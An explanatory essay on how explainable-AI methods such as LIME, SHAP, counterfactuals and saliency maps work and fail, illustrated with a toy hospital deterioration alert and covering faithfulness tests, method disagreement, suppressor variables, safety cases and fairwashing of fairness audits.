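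A toy version of the alert makes the calculations easy to follow. It uses two facts about a patient: whether she is old, and whether her blood contains a lot of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. It predicts these risks of deterioration:

| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Younger patient | 10% | 30% |
| Older patient | 20% | 50% |

The patient in question is old and has high lactate, so her predicted risk is 50%.

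This table is an interpretable model, and anyone who can see it knows the rule for every possible patient. It also shows that high lactate adds 20 points to a younger patient's risk but 30 to an older patient's, a difference that a list of important factors would leave out. Now suppose the vendor keeps the table secret, and the hospital can only enter patients' data and see their risks.

### LIME: imitating the model near one case

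Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds a **local surrogate**, a simple formula that imitates the model for cases similar to the one in question:

1. Make many copies of the patient's record, each with some of her values removed or altered.
2. Run the copies through the model and record its outputs.
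3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble her.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to those outputs.
5. Report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

The toy alert allows only four records. Suppose a record with one change counts half as much as the patient's own, and the record with both changes counts a quarter as much. The best-fitting sum then gives lactate 27 points and age 17, and it predicts a risk of 49% for her instead of 50%. If all four records count equally, lactate gets 25 points and age 15. As the altered records count for less, the points approach 30 and 20. LIME estimates which inputs push the output up or down near this case, but the estimate depends on what the user counts as near.

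If a model behaves irregularly even among very similar cases, there may be no simple sum that describes it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result, which a hospital should ask for.

LIME can also reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which are unrelated to either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so relying on such words improved accuracy on them too.

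### SHAP: sharing out the difference from a baseline

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a baseline prediction and the prediction for the patient among the inputs. SHAP uses the **Shapley value**, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

Take a younger patient with normal lactate as the baseline, with a risk of 10%. The older patient's risk is 50%, so there are 40 points to share. Changing the baseline patient's values into hers one at a time gives different results depending on the order:

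| Order of changes | Points for lactate | Points for age |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lactate, then age (10% → 30% → 50%) | 20 | 20 |
| Age, then lactate (10% → 20% → 50%) | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

Lactate gets 25 points and age 15. The two factors together add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging splits those 10 points equally. For a model with *M* inputs, the general formula is

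> credit for input *i* = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* have the patient's values, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are about a million sets, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the credits from a sample of them.

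Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive method with three properties. The credits add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. But their proof doesn't determine which baseline to use, and the baseline can change the explanation completely:

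| Baseline | Baseline risk | Lactate | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A younger patient with normal lactate | 10% | 25 | 15 |
| An older patient with normal lactate | 20% | 30 | 0 |
| A younger patient with high lactate | 30% | 0 | 20 |
| The average on a ward where half the patients are older and a fifth of each age group have high lactate | 20% | 22 | 8 |

Every row adds up to 50% and correctly describes the same prediction by the same model. SHAP attributes the difference between this patient's prediction and the baseline to her values, so a line such as "main factor: lactate" is incomplete unless it includes the baseline.

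The user must also decide what it means for an input to be missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes two common choices. The program can fill the gap with values from other patients, or with values that are likely given what it knows about this patient. The two choices are equivalent only when the inputs are independent of one another.

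Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for patients with high lactate and 10% for everyone else. A fifth of patients have high lactate, and patients have acidic blood exactly when their lactate is high. The average prediction is 14%, so an explanation for a patient with high lactate has 16 percentage points to divide between lactate and acidity. Filling in missing inputs with values from other patients gives all 16 points to lactate, but it tests the model on patients with high lactate and normal acidity, who don't exist. Filling them in with values that are likely given the patient's known inputs gives 8 points each to lactate and acidity, although the model never uses acidity.

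### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest one the program can find. If the toy alert flags patients at a risk of 25% or more, the patient's calculated risk would have been below the cut-off with normal lactate (20%) but not if she were younger (30%). The explanation is therefore "She would not have been flagged if her lactate had been normal." It leaves out age, even though SHAP gave age 15 points with the first baseline. With a cut-off of 40%, either change would remove the flag, so there are two correct counterfactuals. Martens and colleagues point out that one output can have several satisfactory explanations, which may look inconsistent to the recipient.

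Counterfactuals are unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed record and see whether the flag disappears. Showing that no smaller change would remove the flag requires a search. Both results describe the model, not the patient's body. A drug that lowered her lactate without treating the infection causing it would remove the flag but leave her as ill as before.

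### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

There is usually no answer sheet for explanations, so researchers test them indirectly. Each test can catch a particular kind of failure.

| Test | What passing shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inputs named as important | The output depends on those inputs | Why it depends on them may be unclear |
| Randomize the model's weights | The explanation depends on what the model learned | A method that drew a new random picture each time would pass |
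| Repeat the method | The result is not an accident of sampling | A method that always printed "breathing rate" would pass |
| Compare methods | The conclusion does not depend on one method | The methods may share a mistaken assumption |
| Plant a known rule | The method can recover that kind of rule | The real model may use another kind |

**Removal** is the most direct test of an explanation. Replacing the patient's high lactate with a normal value lowers her predicted risk by 30 points, and replacing her age lowers it by 20, so the test supports an explanation that ranks lactate above age. The test can mislead when inputs can stand in for each other. If a model raises the risk when either lactate or acidity is high, and a patient has both, the predicted risk falls only when both are removed, so testers should also remove inputs in groups. Different ways of removing inputs and measuring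 the effect can also rank the same explanation methods differently. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can make their own method look faithful by choosing a favourable measure, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor chose the measure before seeing the results.

Randomizing a model's weights exposed a serious problem with some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change, but some maps failed this test.

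Maps based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, changed when parts of the network were randomized, and so did GradCAM maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an ordinary edge detector does without using any model.

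Looking at the maps was also a poor way to judge the other methods. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized many layers, but it lost the distinction between evidence for and against the label almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the training labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet the Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit.

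Later work shows that a method can fail the check on one task and pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how testers generate the random weights. A hospital should therefore run the check on its own model and task instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed.

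**Repeating the method** matters because LIME and KernelSHAP both use random samples, so their explanations can change between runs. Martens and colleagues describe a credit decision for which two SHAP runs produced different sets of important inputs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation for a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Across repeated explanations of the predictions for the same 120 people, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

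Patel then rounded ages into three, five or ten bands before passing them to the unchanged model. In all six versions of the test, the credit KernelSHAP assigned to age changed by more than it normally varies between runs. The credit LIME assigned did so in only two, so someone who ran LIME once before and once after the rounding could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the rounding.

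The predicted income category changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP credit while their category stayed the same. The order of the inputs barely changed. Rounding changed the information the model received, so KernelSHAP's larger change is not necessarily a fault. But it does mean an explanation can depend on a data-preparation step that is not mentioned alongside it.

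Retraining the model can have a larger effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely related. Across 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the rest. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind.

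Caraker and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put the two inputs in opposite orders for the two models, a stable ranking must use the same order for both, and a complete ranking cannot call it a tie, so no ranking can be all three. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The averages describe the data and the training method more reliably, but a rejected applicant may want to know about the one model that the lender used.

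### When methods disagree

Data scientists often compare several explanation methods, hoping that agreement will reassure them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

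Agreement between explanation methods varied greatly with the type of data. On images divided into patches, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90. When two gradient-based methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settled such disagreements. In 86% of the answers, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

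Disagreement between explanation methods remains a problem in recent work. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME's overall rankings of the 17 inputs to a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender could accurately report 80% agreement even though the methods disagree about which input matters most.

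These results do not show that any method was wrong. In the toy alert, LIME gave age 17 points and SHAP gave it anything from 0 to 20, and all of those figures followed correctly from their definitions. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods start from different assumptions. Comparing two programs is a better test when both are supposed to calculate the same quantity, such as Shapley values with the same baseline. A large difference then suggests a software error or too few samples.

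### A faithful explanation that credits noise

A tester who **plants a known rule** knows the right answer in advance. The alert in an earlier example flags a patient when three times her breathing rate plus her heart rate exceeds 180. If her breathing rate is 26 and her heart rate is 110, compared with 16 and 80 for a baseline patient, SHAP should give 30 points each to breathing rate and heart rate and none to temperature. If the vendor's software gives a different answer, it has a fault.

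The tester can also plant the rule in the data and train a model on it. This is a different test, because the best model may need an input that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give an example, adapted here by changing one sign. The target is a quantity *z*. One sensor records *z* plus electrical noise, and another records only that noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, which leaves exactly *z*. The table shows two patients with the same *z*. Both sensors average zero, and SHAP uses those averages as its baseline.

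| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| True value of *z* | 5 | 5 |
| Noise | 3 | −4 |
| First sensor (*z* plus noise) | 8 | 1 |
| Second sensor (noise alone) | 3 | −4 |
| Model's output | 5 | 5 |
| SHAP credit for the first sensor | 8 | 1 |
| SHAP credit for the second sensor | −3 | 4 |

For the second patient, the noise gets four-fifths of the credit for a perfect prediction. The explanation is faithful because the model does use the second sensor. The removal test would confirm this, because replacing that reading with its average of zero would change the outputs to 8 and 1, both wrong. But a doctor would be mistaken to conclude that the second sensor carries information about *z*.

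Statisticians call such an input a **suppressor variable**. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a reading is unusual for a patient of that age. A doctor who sees age named in the explanation could conclude that the disease is more common in old people.

The problem affects most popular methods. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that, in a simple two-input example, most of the methods they studied give credit to a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same in simulations with SHAP, LIME and several other methods, but says the size of the effect in real applications is hard to estimate.

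Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure, because people use explanations to learn which inputs are related to the outcome. They favour methods that examine each input's relationship with the target separately, which would assign the second sensor no importance. But SHAP is more useful to an engineer who needs to know what happens if that sensor breaks. Because the two groups of methods serve different purposes, the hospital should decide what it needs to know before choosing between them.

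### What attributions cannot reveal about the model

If an alert shows that breathing rate added 20 points to a patient's risk, a nurse may assume that faster breathing would raise the predicted risk further, but the 20 points don't show that. Suppose two alerts use only breathing rate, and both predict a 10% risk at 16 breaths a minute and 30% at 26. With a baseline of 16, SHAP gives breathing rate 20 points in both alerts for a patient at 26. Above 26, however, the predicted risk keeps rising in one alert and falls in the other, where it peaked at 24.

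Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this problem is very general. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, the credit for an input depends only on its own function.

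SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The researchers prove that, for any method with both, a model can behave in any way near the patient's value, whatever credit the method gives that input. Someone who infers the behaviour from the credit alone therefore cannot guarantee doing better than guessing. In the worst case, the share of true cases they detect is no higher than their false positive rate.

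The theorem applies only if the models under consideration are flexible enough to behave differently in different regions of the input space, and the baseline includes values some distance from the patient's own. Moderately complex neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients. It also does not show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although Caraker and colleagues describe it that way.

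It also describes the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input.

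Their alternative is to test the model directly. The hospital can enter the patient's record again with breathing rates of 27, 28 and 30 and see how the predicted risk changes. This takes more work when several inputs may act together. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than one percentage point. The test detects such an effect over 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. That example assumes a limit on how sharply the model can respond, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

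### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A post hoc explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere, and the person relying on it usually can't tell where. An interpretable model avoids this problem, and Rudin argues that it is often just as accurate.

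Others are less sure about the last point. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Jia and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as a complex one.

The hospital can check whether that is true of its own alert by comparing it with the best readable model it could build from the same records. The readable National Early Warning Score would miss 40 more deteriorating patients than the alert, but it is a general-purpose tool, so that comparison doesn't test Rudin's argument. If the hospital's own readable model caught 595 patients and the alert 600, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, and the hospital would have little reason to accept an opaque alert.

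Haufe and colleagues also object that being able to read a rule does not show why it works. The model that subtracts one sensor from another is as easy to read as a model can be, yet a reader could still wrongly conclude that the second sensor helps the prediction because it carries information about *z*. They accept that a model with few inputs leaves fewer to investigate, which is a practical advantage for a hospital with limited staff.

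Rudin's advice is hardest to follow when the input is an X-ray or a page of notes, because nobody can write a useful points table for millions of pixels. Post hoc explanations are also weakest for these inputs. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg about extended Shapley values, which give credit to combinations of inputs as well as single inputs. These values can describe a model exactly if they cover the largest combinations of inputs the model uses, but 20 inputs already form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The guarantee is therefore most useful for models simple enough to read without an explanation.

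The hospital can still test specific suspicions about a large model. If it suspects that an X-ray system relies on a watermark showing which clinic took the image, it can cover the watermark on 500 X-rays and count how many results change.

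## What an explanation can show about correctness and fairness

Even if the hospital's tests confirm that "breathing rate" is the main reason for most of the alert's flags, that doesn't show that those flags are right or that the alert treats every ethnic group alike. Explanations are better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones, though one kind of explanation does confirm an answer.

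Phillips and colleagues point out that explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, so there are four combinations of the two. In each case below, the nurse's screen shows "main factor: breathing rate".

| | The flag was right | The flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The alert responded to rapid breathing, and the patient deteriorated overnight. | The alert responded to rapid breathing, but the patient had just climbed the stairs and stayed well. |
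| **Unfaithful explanation** | The alert responded to a blood test that a worried doctor had ordered, and the patient deteriorated. | The alert responded to a mistyped birth date that made the patient 110 years old, and the patient stayed well. |

A nurse who reads the line cannot tell which of the four patients she has. Half of the alert's 1,200 flags are false alarms, whether or not the explanations are faithful. If every explanation were faithful, 600 of them would accurately describe why the alert raised a false alarm.

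The printed reasons could help the nurse if some of them accompany errors more often than others. Suppose 300 of the past flags named heart rate and only 60 of those (20%) were right, while 540 of the other 900 (60%) were right. She would then have good reason to treat heart-rate flags with more caution. But the hospital would have learned this by comparing the flags with what happened to the patients, and the pattern would be just as useful if the explanations were unfaithful.

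### A bad reason can refute a claim

A single look at a model's reasons is sometimes enough to stop people from using it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, a US project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

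The rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia was true of the records. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would take away the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model on held-out records could not have exposed this danger, because those patients had received the same care, so the rule made the predictions more accurate.

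Nobody could interpret the neural networks, but the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns they could not see, such as a low predicted risk for pregnant women who had also received intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could correct it there by changing one weight.

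Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model, of the same family as Amsterdam's Smart Check, on one of the project's datasets of 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method. The readable model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that the latter two groups had also received earlier or more intensive care.

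The asthma rule shows that the model cannot safely decide who goes home, though it may still predict deaths under existing care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) accordingly calls such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The researchers recognized the fault because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone without that knowledge might have taken the rule for a discovery. Confirming that a model is right by examining its reasons depends even more on outside knowledge. The readable model also gives patients with cancer a higher risk, which agrees with medical opinion. A doctor who approves of that term has checked its direction, but not whether the increase is the right size or whether patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a 10% risk. A doctor could approve of all 56 terms in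 the model and still not know how often its predictions are right.

A reason that looks absurd may still be sound, so refutation can also go wrong. In the earlier example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, a doctor who removed age from the model as irrelevant would make its predictions worse. The pneumonia researchers had a stronger case because they could explain how the asthma pattern arose and whom it would harm.

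### When checking the explanation checks the answer

Some explanations contain everything a person needs to confirm the output. Suppose prescribing software warns that an order for 1,000 mg of a drug is too high because the guideline allows 15 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 40 kg, which makes the limit 600 mg. A pharmacist can look up the guideline, weigh the patient and repeat the multiplication. If all three are right, the order exceeds the limit, even if the software produced the warning by guesswork.

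*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people check whether the AI's answer is correct. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Many hard mathematical problems also have solutions that can take a very long time to find but very little time to check.

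A failed check is less conclusive than a successful one. If the drawn route crosses a wall, another route may still exist. If the patient in the dose example weighs 60 kg, the software's calculation is wrong, but the dose still exceeds the 900 mg limit for that weight, so the warning is correct.

Whether an explanation lets someone check an answer also depends on the question. A route to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld make a similar point about software that highlights text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects makes it plausible that the review is favourable but doesn't confirm it, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

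For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than whether people can use it to check the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a proof afterwards. The proof doesn't reflect how they found the answer, but others can use it to confirm that the answer is right. A printout of every weight in a large linear model is completely faithful, but readers couldn't use it to check the model's decision.

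Few of the outputs that matter in medicine, welfare or criminal justice come with such a proof. The hospital alert predicts a future event that depends partly on facts missing from the records, so no chain of reasoning could prove that the patient will deteriorate. The nurse can check whether the hospital's protocol calls for a doctor at 26 breaths a minute. If it does, calling one is justified, but this doesn't prove the alert right. The pharmacist's check is similarly limited because it shows only that the order breaks the guideline, and even 600 mg might be too much for a patient with failing kidneys.

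### Explanations inside a safety case

Explanations that prove nothing by themselves can still support part of a larger argument. Jia and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. A patient who comes off too early may need the breathing tube put back urgently, and one who stays on too long risks pneumonia. The network had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression, so the researchers chose it over a model that people could read. Three of their sub-claims rest on explanations:

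| Sub-claim | Type of explanation | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of training data respects the safety requirement | Influential training cases, the past patients who most affected a given prediction | For one test patient, records of people who had needed the tube put back within 48 hours tended to push the prediction the wrong way, so the researchers left such records out |
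| The model is robust | Counterfactuals | For one patient, the smallest of the changes that reversed the prediction altered five of the 25 inputs |
| The model relies on clinically relevant factors | Feature attributions, averaged over all patients | Sedation level, oxygen supply, ventilator mode and two airway pressures ranked highest |

The third sub-claim has the best support, but much of that support comes from outside the explanation. The attributions rank the inputs, and the researchers argued that the ranking was sensible by comparing it with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and with clinicians' opinions. The other two sub-claims each depend on a single patient. Jia and colleagues accept that one patient cannot establish robustness and mark that part of the argument as undeveloped. The software's three counterfactuals also do not show whether a smaller change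 would have reversed the prediction.

Jia and colleagues give several reasons why explanations are not enough. Researchers have not agreed how to measure the quality of an explanation, so the safety case includes separate goals for justifying the choice of method. Post hoc explanations are also imperfect, and they describe what a model does, but clinicians have to judge whether it should do it. Only test results support the sub-claim about performance, and the researchers expect hospitals would often need clinical trials before using such a model.

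A safety case also has to cover dangers that arise outside the model, and explanations rarely reach those. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, studied a model that helped Rotterdam choose welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model accounted for 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, and the city retired it in 2021. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, identified five ways in which the system could become unsafe:

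- The training data contain unsuitable or biased inputs.
- Staff cannot interpret the scores well enough to correct them.
- Recipients never learn that a model selected them.
- Complaints arrive only after the harm has begun.
- The model selects the same innocent people again and again.

Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that explanations, even if faithful and easy to understand, could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, the second and the fourth. Telling people how the city chose them is an administrative task. Preventing repeated investigations requires a rule about how often the city may investigate someone, or a change to the model. A simpler type of model would not have solved the problem either, because this one had 315 inputs. Some of the counterfactuals the researchers generated for it required changing as many as 70 inputs, which is useless advice for a person on welfare.

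The study is an analysis of what could have gone wrong in one system, so the proportion may differ in others. Some hazards also do more damage than others, so two of the five hazards do not necessarily account for two-fifths of the harm. The study still gives a useful test for any vendor who offers explanations as a safety measure, which is to list the ways the whole system could hurt someone and check which of them a perfect explanation would prevent.

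### Why a list without ethnicity does not show fairness

The hospital alert does not receive patients' ethnicity as an input, so no faithful attribution list will include it. Yet the alert catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate in Group A and only 60% of those who deteriorate in Group B.

One possible cause is the time since a nurse last measured the patient's vital signs, if the alert uses this as an input. Suppose the alert catches 90% of deteriorating patients with frequent measurements but only 40% of those with infrequent ones, in both groups alike. The whole gap could then come from how often nurses take the measurements:

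| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deteriorating patients with frequent measurements | 480 | 80 |
| Of these, caught (90%) | 432 | 72 |
| Deteriorating patients with infrequent measurements | 120 | 120 |
| Of these, caught (40%) | 48 | 48 |
| Total caught | 480 of 600 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The alert treats patients with identical records identically. But the time since the last measurement is a proxy for ethnicity, because it is long for 60% of the deteriorating patients in Group B and only 20% of those in Group A. An attribution list might well include this input, but it would not show that the input differs between the groups, and a doctor would probably consider it a sensible clinical input.

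Inspecting inputs one at a time is impractical in a large model. Buszydlik and colleagues calculate that the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model form 49,455 pairs. Journalists who examined the model for bias against single mothers needed about five inputs to describe that group. Even when an analyst finds a suspicious input, deciding whether it is legitimate generally takes expert advice.

In the ventilator study, ethnicity was one of the inputs, and Jia and colleagues report that its average attribution was close to zero. This is some evidence that the network made little direct use of patients' recorded ethnicity. It does not show whether the predictions were equally accurate for each ethnic group, which the researchers could have checked by splitting the test results by ethnicity.

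An explanation that lists ethnicity as a reason doesn't show that the alert is unfair, either. If the hospital closed the gap by lowering the cut-off for Group B, ethnicity would become one of the true reasons for some flags. Someone who judged fairness by the list of reasons would consider the alert less fair, while someone who judged it by missed patients would consider it fairer. No explanation could show which standard to prefer.

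### What explanations can add to a fairness test

Explanations are neither a precondition for fairness nor a guarantee of it. An auditor can show that a model meets a statistical standard of fairness by comparing results between groups, without explaining any output. Smart Check was readable throughout, but its errors still fell unevenly. Many researchers nevertheless claim more for explanations. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, found seven typical claims in 175 articles. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness in general. Some articles treat them as a precondition for fairness, and others come close to treating them as a guarantee.

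The other six claims are narrower. According to these claims, explanations help people report whether a model meets formal measures of fairness, find the sources of unfairness, reduce it, judge for themselves whether a system is fair, see it as fairer, or build in their own idea of fairness. The claim about sources is one of the more plausible. Once the hospital knows about its 20-point gap, an attribution list that includes the time since the last measurement gives it a possible source to investigate. Explanations may also make people see a system as fairer, but that would be a poor reason to provide them, because a false explanation could have the same effect. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify the explanation method, the kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits.

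Explanations may also reveal unfairness that the results do not yet show. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a review of more than 300 publications, describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 50 or more, and each $1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points for applicants in one group and four points for applicants in the other. Two applicants, one from each group, would both score 80 without debt. If each owes $5,000, they score 70 and 60, and both get the loan. If each owes $10,000, they score 60 and 40, and only the first gets it. Auditors might find equal approval rates in a year when few applicants had large debts, but anyone who read the formula would see that it deducts twice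 as many points for the second group's debt.

When nobody can read a model's formula, an auditor can enter the same applicant twice, changing only the group, and compare the results. This works if the group is an input. If the model uses a proxy such as a postcode, the auditor has to decide what else about the applicant would differ if the group did, which requires assumptions about causes. Popoola and Sheppard argue, based on a proof sketch, that without such assumptions no post hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

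### Explanations that hide unfairness

An explanation can be wrong by accident, but a company that fears an audit has a motive to choose one that makes its model look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed that a simple, readable stand-in can closely imitate an unfair model while looking considerably fairer.

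Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how closely such stand-ins can match the models they are supposed to explain. The researchers used four datasets and four measures of fairness, and considered only stand-ins with less than half the unfairness of the original model. These stand-ins still gave the same output as the original for more than 92% of people in a dataset about income, 96% in one about bank marketing, 81% in the COMPAS data and 90% in one about credit card defaults.

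A stand-in can agree with the model on most applicants and still misstate the gap between groups, because that gap can depend on a small number of people. Suppose a model rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 20 percentage points. A stand-in that wrongly shows 100 of those 300 rejections as approvals halves the gap to 10 points, yet it still agrees with the model on 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants, or 95%. A buyer who is told that an explanation is "95% faithful" therefore knows very little about whether it is accurate about fairness.

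Auditors cannot rely on catching the deception by testing the explanation on other people. In the 2021 experiments, the misleading stand-ins matched the model about as well for people outside the group the researchers had built them for. Local explanations are vulnerable too. Aïvodji and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that people can manipulate variants of LIME and SHAP to understate a model's unfairness. These studies show that a dishonest company could mislead auditors, but they don't measure how many companies do. However common the practice is, auditors should calculate fairness from the outputs of the model in use, not from any explanation of it.

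Being able to check an explanation protects people less against unfairness than against error. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023) examined a system that discriminates on purpose and found that it could still give most people a justification they could verify. If people shared all their cases, they would often find contradictions between the justifications. But honest explanations also contradict one another when they reduce a complicated model to a few simple reasons, and the study found no obvious threshold for telling the two kinds of contradiction apart.

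With or without software, a benefits office can discriminate even if it cuts payments only when it finds real errors. Suppose it audits only migrants' claims. Each person who loses money can confirm that the error exists. But other claimants keep their money because nobody checked their equally faulty claims, and only a comparison across all claimants would reveal this.

### Does a well-tested system need an explanation?

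If test results are the main evidence for both correctness and fairness, a system with good results may not need to provide explanations. Several philosophers have argued this, and Buijsman (2026) sets out their case and replies to it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

Alex John London starts from the duty to protect patients from harm. Doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone knew why, and they explain their own decisions imperfectly. London argues that where medicine does not understand the underlying causes, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain leaves some patients undiagnosed and gives others unnecessary tests. If the hospital chose the National Early Warning Score over its alert because staff could follow the score, it would miss 40 more deteriorating patients.

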